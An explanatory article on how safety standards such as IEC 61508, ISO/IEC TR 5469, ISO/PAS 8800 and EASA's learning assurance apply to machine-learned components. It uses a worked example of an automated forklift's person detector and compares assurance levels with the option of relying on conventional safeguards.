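# Assurance for machine-learned components in safety-critical industrial systems

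## Safety assurance and what a learned component changes

Safety assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Operators of aircraft, railways, chemical plants and heavy machinery depend on it. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) defines assurance in aviation as the planned, systematic steps that give people good enough grounds to believe a product or process meets its requirements.

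Much of this work relies on three mechanisms. Assurance levels grade components by the possible harm, and the grade determines how much rigour and evidence a component needs. An independent assessor judges someone else's safety claim, and higher stakes require greater independence from the developer. In the European Union, member states designate some assessors as notified bodies, which examine certain products before manufacturers may sell them. Under an insurance-backed guarantee, a supplier promises to pay if a system underperforms, and an insurer covers the payment. Because the insurer loses money on a bad system, it has a reason to examine the claim carefully before accepting the risk.

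Safety assurance methods were developed for valves, relays and hand-written programs, whose failures engineers could largely list in advance. By contrast, developers use machine learning to fit a learned component's behaviour to data rather than writing it as rules. Engineers disagree about how to assure such components, and most of all about whether assurance can become correspondingly stronger as the possible harm becomes more severe.

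### Hazard, risk and the safety function

An automated forklift carrying pallets through a warehouse where people also walk is a hazard. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), gives the international definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Severity is how bad the harm would be, from a bruised foot to a death. Risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs.

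Any moving truck poses some risk, so engineers aim for a tolerable risk, which is one that people accept in a particular context, based on society's current values. This definition comes from an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes the general functional safety standard IEC 61508. If the risk of the machine without protective measures is higher than the tolerable risk, engineers must reduce it, often with a safety function, an action a system must take to prevent or limit harm.

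A safety function has two parts. The first is what must happen, which engineers derive from a hazard analysis. In an example from the IEC overview, a valve must open within two seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The second is how dependably it must happen, which follows from the risk assessment. If an accident would kill one person about every ten years without protection, a safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years but does not make the accident less deadly.

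The forklift's safety function is to brake when a person steps into its path. Each occasion when the function is needed is called a demand. Several parts must work in sequence, and Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* groups them into sensors, a logic solver such as a computer, and actuating items such as brakes. A dangerous failure anywhere in this chain leaves the function unable to act on a demand. A fault that makes the truck brake for an empty aisle wastes time but does not expose anyone to the hazard the function is meant to control.

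### Random and systematic failures

Random hardware failures come from wear or chance breakdown. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay will stick, but they can estimate a failure rate from the records of thousands of relays. They can then add the failure rates of components in a chain, or calculate how much a second relay would help.

Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or, for learned components, training. Rausand gives the standard definition of a systematic failure as one tied deterministically to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like. If a programmer writes "greater than" for "less than", every copy of the program fails whenever the relevant input occurs, and replacing the computer with an identical one does not fix the error. *SILs explained*, an introduction from Britain's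 Society of Operations Engineers (SOE), adds maintenance errors and inadequate protection against electromagnetic interference to these causes, and notes that rates for such failures are much harder to model or predict.

According to the IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but the spread of complex systems forced them to address systematic failures as well. Its overview cites in support a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The investigators traced 44% of them primarily to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning, so nearly two thirds of the failures were in place before the equipment entered service. Changes after commissioning accounted for another 20%, and operation and maintenance for the remaining 15%. The sample is small enough that reclassifying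 a few incidents would shift the percentages, but specification is the most common cause by a wide margin, and it is also where learned components are weakest.

### Assurance levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each corresponds to a band of failure probabilities. For a function that people need no more than about once a year, the band is a chance of failure per demand. For a function needed more often, it is a number of dangerous failures per hour. Rausand sets out both:

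| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failure per demand | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each step up the scale is a factor of ten. The scale stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), these are the limits of what a single, relatively complex system can currently achieve.

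Other industries have their own scales. Carmakers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) explains that analysts grade a malfunction by the severity of the injuries, by exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and by controllability (how easily the driver can still prevent the accident). A malfunction is rated ASIL D only if it gets the worst grade on all three, and one step down on any of them lowers the rating to C. An airbag that fires unprompted is rated D, while losing the rear lights on both sides is rated A. Aircraft software has design assurance levels (DALs) based on how a failure could affect safety: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or no effect (E). Lohn puts ASIL D at roughly 10⁻⁸ failures an hour and DAL A at roughly 10⁻⁹, but warns that treating the levels as plain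 failure rates oversimplifies the standards.

This warning matters most for software, which does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. The aviation software standard DO-178C states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The level instead determines how developers write requirements, review the design, test the code and control changes, and how many of the checks someone else must carry out. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes verification that becomes more thorough from level D up to level A, as the possible consequences become more serious, with minimal regulatory scrutiny at level E.

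The general standard links this work to numerical failure targets by convention. IEC concedes in the introduction that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but still lets a developer claim the target failure figure for a safety function after meeting all the standard's requirements, which rest on industrial experience and judgement. A SIL 2 claim for a program is thus mainly a claim about how people built it, rather than a failure rate measured over ten million hours of operation. The convention is reasonable as long as the prescribed work finds the mistakes that matter.

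### The forklift's target

Suppose that a person steps into the forklift's path about once per 100 operating hours, and that the risk assessment calls for SIL 2 (fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour). Even a truck that works only 2,000 hours a year then meets 20 demands a year, so the hourly column of the table applies. If the person detector misses a fraction *p* of encounters, it misses *p*/100 encounters per hour on average. To keep this rate below 10⁻⁶, *p* must be below 10⁻⁴, or fewer than one missed encounter in 10,000.

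The same sum gives one in 1,000 for SIL 1, one in 100,000 for SIL 3 and one in a million for SIL 4.

This calculation simplifies by treating missed encounters as the hourly failure rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that, in the frequent-demand mode, the standard equates the probability of a dangerous failure per hour with the rate of hazardous events. That fits a brake valve, which stays jammed until someone repairs it and so fails at the next demand too. A detector, however, can miss a crouching worker and correctly detect the next person a minute later. The calculation also gives the detector the entire failure allowance, although the camera, the computer and the brake have their own failure rates. A real design would therefore need a detector somewhat better than one miss in 10,000.

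The choice of SIL 2 is realistic. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, reports that driverless industrial trucks need "performance level d" for both person detection and brake control. Performance levels are the machinery industry's grades, and level d covers the same range of dangerous failure rates per hour as SIL 2. But the standard's 2020 edition, since replaced by a 2023 edition, covers a truck that must stop before it touches a stationary person. It does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path, which is the forklift's case. A manufacturer relying on that edition would have had to justify a target for them separately.

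Many camera-based detectors already on the market only warn a human driver. Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV's *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), a German industry guide, covers person detection around forklifts under camera and assistance systems. A warning system can rest on lighter evidence. DGUV Test, the test body of the German accident insurers, describes a test in *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026). A person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions around a parked machine, and in at least ten more behind a partial screen, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. The system must detect the person every time. This pass mark is strict, but the test consists of some dozens of trials and excludes heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke. If the trials were as hard as real encounters, a detector that missed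 one person in 200, fifty times the forklift's allowance, would still complete 60 trials without a miss about three times in four.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers commonly use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find out how a system could fail dangerously. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes it as one of the basic tools. Analysts list each component and its function on a worksheet, with a separate row for every way the component can fail. Each row also records the causes of the failure, its effect on the system and the severity of that effect. Rausand shows an extended version that adds the rate of each failure mode and whether automatic diagnostics would detect it.

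For the forklift, one row might be "brake valve sticks closed". The truck does not stop, so the failure is dangerous, and it goes undetected until someone tests the brake. Another row might be "camera cable breaks". This failure is also dangerous, but a simple monitor detects the missing signal and stops the truck.

The analysts then do arithmetic on the rows. One result is the safe failure fraction, the share of all hardware failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

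safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (safe + all dangerous)

IEC 61508 uses this fraction to cap the level a designer may claim. For a complex subsystem with no backup, a fraction between 60% and 90% permits at most SIL 1, and one between 90% and 99% permits at most SIL 2. In an invented example, such a subsystem has 400 safe failures per billion hours, 540 dangerous but detected failures, and 60 dangerous and undetected ones. The fraction is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%, which permits SIL 2. If the analysts overlooked a dangerous, undetectable failure mode with a rate of 100 per billion hours, their worksheet would still show 94%, but the true fraction would be 940 out of 1,100, or about 85%, which permits only SIL 1.

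The method therefore assumes that the list of failure modes is nearly complete. A mode missing from the list has no rate or safeguard, and its omission makes the result look better than it should. The assumption is plausible for a valve, since valves fail in a modest number of ways and maintenance crews have seen most of them. For larger systems, analysts prompt themselves with guide words such as "too early", "too late" and "opposite". Even then, according to the IET guide, parts can interact to produce accident sequences that no formal analysis identified. Unlisted failures, those that no one identified before the system went into use, also occurred before machine learning was introduced.

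### What a learned component lacks

Engineers tolerate learned components because the alternatives are restrictive. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory hall where workers, automated vehicles and robot arms share the floor. Conventional protection there means cages, light barriers and robots that run well below their possible speed. The team, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, wanted a robot arm that stops for a person but keeps working when a vehicle passes, which requires a detector that can distinguish people from vehicles.

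No one can write down in full what such a detector should do. The Fraunhofer team asks "What defines a human?" and calls it a paradox that machine learning is most useful exactly where an exact formal specification is impossible. The training data represent the specification instead. Developers can still define an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The team's domain covers lighting, dust, the layout of the hall and the things that move in it, and it specifies a human walking speed of 1,600 millimetres a second. But the team judges a complete specification at the outset infeasible and rules out deriving definite safety requirements for the model's performance. It proposes instead to train and evaluate the model, find the shortcomings, revise the domain and the data, and repeat until the evidence supports a safety argument.

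Iteration narrows the gap but does not close it. The National Academies study concludes that a specification made of data will always be incomplete, because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. If the forklift's training pictures include a worker standing upright and a worker bent double, the detector should also recognise one who is half bent. Smoothness is inherently difficult to ensure for some learning algorithms.

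Written specifications also have gaps. The IET guide gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which looks unambiguous until the signal breaks down or a police officer waves the traffic through. On specification alone, the difference between conventional and learned components may be one of degree. But when a conventional system misbehaves, an engineer can trace the behaviour to the rule that caused it and find the missing case. A learned component may have formed rules that do not match the way people describe the problem, in which case it is hard to explain an error or identify the missing case.

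Code review fails for the same reason. With a conventional braking program, as Lohn describes it, the designer decides in advance how the vehicle will respond to each reading of radar and speed, and writes those decisions into code that others can review and test. No one makes those decisions explicitly for a learned component, and its response to a particular scene emerges in use, after testing and certification are over. Reviewers can still check the training program, which is ordinary software, and inspect the labels on the data. But training produces a very large set of numbers, and no line in it corresponds to "brake for a person". The National Academies study found that formal methods do not scale to large neural networks, so mathematical proof offers limited help and verification has to rely on testing.

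In the list of failure modes, an analyst can add a row that reads "detector misses a person", and its effect on the forklift is clear, but its causes are hard to list. The IET guide suggests generic entries such as inaccurate prediction, distribution shift and model uncertainty, but each covers an indefinite number of concrete failures. The National Academies study mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, a cause that an analyst would be unlikely to list beforehand. A forklift detector trained in a warehouse where everyone wore a yellow vest might similarly rely on the vest to detect people. Unfamiliar vehicles, new kinds of load and other novelties also keep appearing within the operating domain. A second learned component can flag novelty, but only imperfectly, because networks tend to learn only the features that their training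 task required and can miss differences that didn't matter in training.

In the terms of the standards, a learned detector's misses are systematic failures, because a typical detector makes the same mistake each time it is given the same image. They look random on the warehouse floor because people walk into view in many different ways, and a small share of those appearances trigger a miss. That share depends on who walks by, so a measured value should not be treated like the failure rate of a relay.

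As an invented example, suppose the forklift's detector misses one in 20,000 ordinary pedestrians, but one in 50 of those carrying a large box that hides the torso. If box carriers make up 0.1% of encounters, the overall miss rate is about one in 14,000, which is within the allowed rate. If the warehouse changes its packing routine and box carriers rise to 1% of encounters, the miss rate becomes about one in 4,000, two and a half times the allowed rate, even though the truck and its software are unchanged. This is distribution shift, a mismatch between the conditions in the training data and those in use. The National Academies study explains that learned components are prone to this form of shift because training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by accepting more errors on rare cases.

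Standards bodies have begun to address AI in safety-related systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies its uses, and ISO/PAS 8800 is dedicated to the car industry. For industrial machinery, Kurzidem and colleagues found in April 2026 that the standards applied the same requirements to AI as to conventional software and gave little guidance on which models, error-reducing methods or measures of safety would meet them. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification they considered most promising, was still in development.

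## The view that learned components can be given assurance levels

Several standards committees are keeping assurance levels for learned components and changing only the techniques used to meet them. They argue that the possible harm sets the level, however engineers build the protective device. A forklift that fails to brake does the same harm whether its detector is a light beam or a neural network, so the detector's target stays at SIL 2.

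When software entered safety systems, the standards kept the levels and attached development techniques to them, which is a precedent for changing only the techniques. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), extends the catalogue of such techniques to AI. A common scale also helps buyers, since a warehouse operator can specify SIL 2 for a whole braking function without knowing which of its parts are learned.

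### Whether AI needs a SIL

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) sets out the argument in full. Braband works for the rail company Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland. They point out that a hazard analysis already treats any control system as a black box. Analysts look at how a wrong output would affect people and ignore what is inside the box, so they can determine a SIL for an AI system by the usual methods. An assistance system that a human can always override normally has no SIL, but a nursing robot that carries patients surely needs one.

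How a component works internally matters again when an assessor checks whether the system meets its level. The software part of IEC 61508 marks "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards, which seems to rule AI out. Braband and Schäbe interpret this entry as covering only AI that rearranges a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable, and not AI that performs the function it was designed for. They argue that the standard's underlying requirement is predictability, and that statistical predictability is enough.

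They therefore treat machine learning as a form of statistics, in which training fits a function to data much as a student fits a straight line to points. A fitted line can misrepresent the data, as the statistician Francis Anscombe showed in 1973 with four sets of points whose summary statistics agree to two decimal places. A straight line suits only one set. Of the others, one follows a curve, one contains an outlier, and one has a single distant point that determines the slope. A good score therefore does not show that the model is right, and an assessor also has to examine the form of the model, whether the data represent real use, and how the developers handled outliers.

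For neural networks, Braband and Schäbe take some reassurance from the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a network with a single hidden layer can come as close as desired to any continuous function if it has enough nodes. The theorem addresses only approximation error, the gap between the true function and the best one the chosen type of model can represent. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, distinguishes this from two other sources of error. Estimation error comes from training on a limited sample, and optimisation error comes from a training algorithm that stops short of the best fit. A network that recognises every worker in the forklift's path may well exist, but training on a set of warehouse pictures may not find it.

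Since a fitted model will sometimes be wrong, Braband and Schäbe propose to charge its errors to the system's allowance for random dangerous failures. Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Within each group the measurements follow a bell curve, and the program labels everything up to a threshold *z* as "left". If the dangerous error is to label a left object "right", its probability is

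α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*) ÷ σ)

where *m* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left group, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The program has to estimate *m* and σ from a sample. The calculation therefore uses pessimistic values for both, and adds 2γ to the error, where γ is the chance that a true value is worse than the pessimistic one. SIL 1 permits a failure probability of 0.1 per demand. The two engineers give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and split the algorithm's 0.05 equally between α and 2γ.

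With α at 0.025, the threshold has to lie about two standard deviations above the left group's mean. Braband and Schäbe leave SIL 4 to the reader as an exercise. In the same proportions, α falls to 0.000025 and the threshold moves out to about four standard deviations. A sample of 1,000 objects would almost certainly contain none that far out, so the result depends on the bell curve holding in a range where the sample has no data. They call the example academic because of a related limitation: it assumes the true model is known.

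The same split would make the forklift's target stricter. If the camera, computer and brake take half of the SIL 2 allowance, the detector can miss no more than one encounter in 20,000, instead of one in 10,000. If half of the detector's share is reserved for statistical uncertainty, its calculated miss rate has to be below one in 40,000.

A budget of this kind works only if the miss rate is stable. In the earlier example, a new packing routine more than tripled the rate without any change to the truck. Braband and Schäbe anticipate this problem and require every copy of a system to operate in an environment similar to the one in which it was trained, with written rules about that environment if necessary. The warehouse could include its packing routine in those rules, but only if someone knew that the routine affected the miss rate.

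They judge a service record to be an impractical alternative, because it would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. One forklift operating 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years to reach the SIL 1 figure and 150,000 years to reach the SIL 4 figure.

The paper ends with an open problem. An engineer has a set of points on a plane, sorted into two classes by an unknown rule, and knows only that the classification is safety-related. What practically checkable assumptions would let the engineer argue that a classifier meets IEC 61508? If no one can answer, the paper concludes, at least some types of AI algorithm are unusable for safety functions. According to the paper, the two easy routes until then are using AI where no one can get hurt and having a simple conventional system check its dangerous decisions. The argument therefore supports assigning a level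 to a learned component much more firmly than it supports claiming that a component has met one.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 offers guidance, not binding requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Its classification scheme has two dimensions. The usage level describes how the AI bears on the safety function. In this table, the forklift examples are invented:

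| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A person detector that triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make such decisions | A diagnostic program that reports a worn brake sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, where it can make decisions about the function automatically | A tool that writes the braking program |
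| B2 | Used only in development, without making such decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that affects how often the truck meets people |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A pallet counter on a separate computer |

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a more realistic case of level D. The system forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. Operators can use the forecast to act early, but an independent, conventional shutdown system closes the valves regardless of the forecast.

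The technology class describes how far known methods can assure the safety of the AI. Engineers can develop and review a class I component entirely under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough alone, but they are enough when combined with other known methods. For class III, no one has identified a sufficient set of methods.

The class depends largely on how well people understand what the component models. According to ISO/IEC, compatibility with safety requirements can be demonstrated if a known scientific relationship links the component's inputs to its outputs, but is hard to demonstrate without one. A learned model that estimates the forklift's stopping distance from its speed and load might qualify for class I, because engineers can check it against the physics of braking. They can't check a model that detects people in the same way, because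 no comparable theory describes what a person looks like.

A component's usage level and class together determine how it can be assured. A class I component can follow the existing standards at any usage level. Inside a safety function, a class II component needs additional requirements, and the scheme provides no route for a class III component. At level D the class hardly matters, because the safety function does not depend on the AI. Flehmig and colleagues note that level D even allows a model to keep learning in service. Inside a safety function, this would be a serious problem because, as ISO/IEC warn, the component's behaviour would gradually drift from what engineers had tested.

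The forklift's person detector is at level A1 because its output decides whether the truck brakes. It cannot be in class I, because it has no complete specification and no code in which a reviewer could trace the decision to brake. It belongs in class II if data checks, robustness tests and similar methods provide enough confidence, and in class III if they do not. Engineers disagree about whether they do. The scheme's two dimensions do not include severity, although it should affect the answer. Methods that can establish a miss rate of one in 1,000, the forklift's figure for SIL 1, may be useless for establishing one in a million. The same detector could therefore reasonably count as class II on a slow cart and class III on a machine that needs SIL 4.

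### The three-stage realisation principle

TR 5469 provides a procedure for components whose compliance with existing standards cannot be shown directly. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft, lists three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data (training), and processing inputs to generate outputs. At each stage, developers select the properties they need, such as robustness or verifiability. They then turn each property into specific questions, choose methods to answer them and set acceptance criteria.

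For the forklift, completeness would be an important property of the data. Developers would check whether the pictures include every posture, load and kind of lighting in the operating domain. They would also count the pictures in each category and set a minimum. To check robustness during training, they might add dust or blur to the pictures and limit how many detections the model may lose. Before assessing the outputs, they must define a correct result. Egawa and Mariani list performance measures for pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. Sequence measures matter most for the forklift, since one encounter produces many images and a missed detection in a single image may be harmless.

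Only one of these criteria, the permitted share of missed encounters, comes from the risk assessment. The procedure does not use the limit of one miss in 10,000 to set a minimum number of pictures of crouching workers or a permitted loss of detections in dust.

The new methods need to cover only part of the component. The presentation divides an AI system into layers, from the application and the machine-learning framework down through compilers and libraries to machine code and hardware. Engineers already have experience assuring compilers and computers, and an annex of TR 5469 goes through the software part of IEC 61508 to establish how it applies to AI elements. This supports the committees' case that the existing standards should be added to rather than replaced.

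### From a safety target to training pictures in ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry has gone further in connecting risk assessment to data. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers use ISO/PAS 8800 with two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, and ISO 21448 covers functions that perform inadequately even without a fault. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive an AI system's requirements from its intended function, the safety requirements assigned to it, the definition of its inputs, and the weaknesses found through analysis and during operation.

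Hawkins (2025) works through an example for the British standards body BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. An automated car has a camera and a learned component that detects road signs. Analysts first use existing car standards to decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They then use the number of stop signs on such a stretch to calculate the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera films each sign in many frames, designers can work out how many frames the component must detect the sign in, and at what distance, for the car to stop comfortably.

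The result is three safety requirements:

- The component must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins translates the requirements into mean average precision because developers do not train detectors to targets in metres. This common score combines missed detections, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes the detector draws around objects. It must stay at or above 0.90 across four grades each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

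Requirements for the data follow from these. The pictures must represent what the car's camera would see and show signs found on British roads. Every box must enclose the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. Each type of sign needs the same number of pictures, and every viable combination of conditions must appear.

The example uses about 52,000 pictures from Germany, covering 43 types of sign. Developers remove the signs that Britain does not use, discard surplus speed limit signs, merge rare wildlife warnings into one type and use generative AI to add rain. Synthetic pictures are hard to avoid because the listed conditions give 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible, while the collection averages only about 1,200 pictures per type of sign.

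People who took no part in development then assemble a separate set of images for verification. The set includes extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The selected model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. If that tolerance is not enough, developers can add data, change the design or restrict the car to lighter fog.

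With this method, an assessor who asks why the training set contains so many pictures of wet signs can trace the answer back to a permitted number of missed signs, which depends on severity. However, Hawkins gives no value for that number, and the link from signs to frames is weak.

Suppose the forklift's camera takes ten frames of each person and its detector recognises people in 95% of all frames. If the missed frames occur independently, the detector misses a person in all ten about once in ten trillion encounters. But a detector that never recognises one person in 20, and recognises everyone else in every frame, also scores 95%, even though it misses 500 times as many people as the target allows. A worker behind a large box probably looks much the same in all ten frames, so developers need a requirement for whole encounters as well as one for individual frames.

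*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) criticizes PAS 8800 more broadly for defining what developers must achieve without specifying how they should verify and quantify it.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has set an explicit limit on severity. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, EASA explains that it classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, then adjusts the assurance requirements to the effect on safety, as for conventional systems. Level 1 systems assist a human, level 2 systems work in a team with a human, and level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement.

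The central concept is learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA's definition, which in summary is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new and disturbed inputs. EASA's concept papers, which preceded the proposal, break this down into objectives. Applicants must document where their data came from, test on independent data, show that the model behaves the same on the aircraft's own computer, and give quantified bounds on how well it generalises to inputs outside its training data.

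EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, calls for assurance effort to match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. But Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting applications only if they have no learned parts at design assurance levels A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures, and if all learned parts finish learning before they enter service. They attribute the exclusion from levels A and B to a lack of operational experience and of accepted assurance techniques, and expect EASA to revisit it as techniques improve.

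A joint industry committee has set the same limit in its draft standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), applicants still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and may not use the document if the assessment requires a level stricter than C or its equivalents in air traffic control. Within that limit, the effect of a failure on safety determines which objectives developers must meet and what evidence they must produce.

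Test coverage helps explain why the limit lies there. Under the software standard DO-178C, testers of level C software must run every statement at least once. At level B they must also exercise every decision in each direction, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test achieves 100% coverage. Coverage therefore provides almost no evidence about a learned component, although it is one of the measures that make level A stricter than level C.

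Collins Aerospace agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. They chose a level D function, in which a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that engineers have shown learned components to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in selected applications, such as classifying runway signs, but concludes that the standard methods are insufficient above level C.

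The forklift would probably fall outside the limit. Aviation regulators class a failure that could kill a small number of passengers as hazardous, which corresponds to level B. A forklift can do comparable harm by crushing a worker, but the industrial standards have no equivalent limit, so its manufacturer can attempt SIL 2.

The FAA has a different concern about the draft, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It thinks the committee has emphasized the development process too much and evaluation of the finished component too little. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

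The underlying disagreement is over whether a learned component's errors have a meaningful rate. Braband and Schäbe allocate part of the failure budget to these errors. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and with the acceptance of some errors. A "correct" model in this sense is one whose errors stay below a threshold that someone still has to choose.

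### Drafts in progress

As of early December 2026, much of this material is unfinished. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is to follow TR 5469 and set actual requirements. Engineers are to use part 1 alongside the existing functional safety standards (DIN, the German standards body, *Artificial intelligence*, project page). Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, catalogue entry). In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft.

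In August 2025, the aviation committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. An earlier ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 as the target. Reports on use cases and other supporting information are due in mid-2027.

EASA promised a second proposal for 2026 that would build the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation, as Bailey reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In September, EASA did not include this proposal among its recent work. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a third issue of its concept paper, which widens its technical guidance to cover level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error.

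### Numbers left to judgement

*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, the certification company Nemko's guide to the report of that name, lists the lack of quantitative SIL mappings for AI among the report's limitations. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, states that AI models are typically built for an accuracy of 80% to 99%, which falls short of the hazard rates for SILs. Accuracy and hourly hazard rates are different quantities, but the forklift's figures allow a conversion. If a detector recognises people in 99% of encounters and there is one encounter per 100 hours, it produces 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, which is ten times the limit for SIL 1 and a hundred times the limit for SIL 2.

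Better detectors can narrow the gap, but a manufacturer also needs to know what evidence would show that they have narrowed it. The documents do not specify how many independent test encounters a SIL 2 claim needs, how closely these must resemble the warehouse, or how much more evidence SIL 3 would require. EASA's objective on generalisation comes closest because it requires a quantified bound, but the agency does not yet accept learned components at the levels where that bound would have to be tightest.

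The committees can reply that conventional software has no such derivation either, since IEC 61508 accepts prescribed work in place of a measured failure rate. But that convention rests on industrial experience, and whether stricter work lowers failure rates is disputed even for conventional software. Learned components have a much shorter record, which EASA and the FAA are trying to build up by starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. The forklift's manufacturer has no such sequence to follow and has to agree with an assessor, case by case, on what evidence would demonstrate a miss rate of one in 10,000.

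## The view that a conventional safeguard should carry the safety claim

Other engineers would leave the learned component ungraded, or give it a low level, and rely on a conventional safeguard, meaning a simple non-learned device or program that can override it. Braband and Schäbe offered this as one of their two easy routes. The hydrogen system that Flehmig and colleagues describe works this way, since its shutdown valves close regardless of the learned forecast. On the forklift, the person detector would help the truck slow down early, while a laser scanner connected to the brake would have to meet SIL 2.

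When a conventional safeguard such as a scanner carries the safety claim, engineers can list the ways it fails, measure failure rates on thousands of identical units and review its short program line by line. No one has to show that a neural network misses fewer than one person in 10,000, and developers can retrain the network every week without reopening the safety claim. If the possible harm calls for a stricter safety level, the extra evidence concerns a device assessors already know how to examine.

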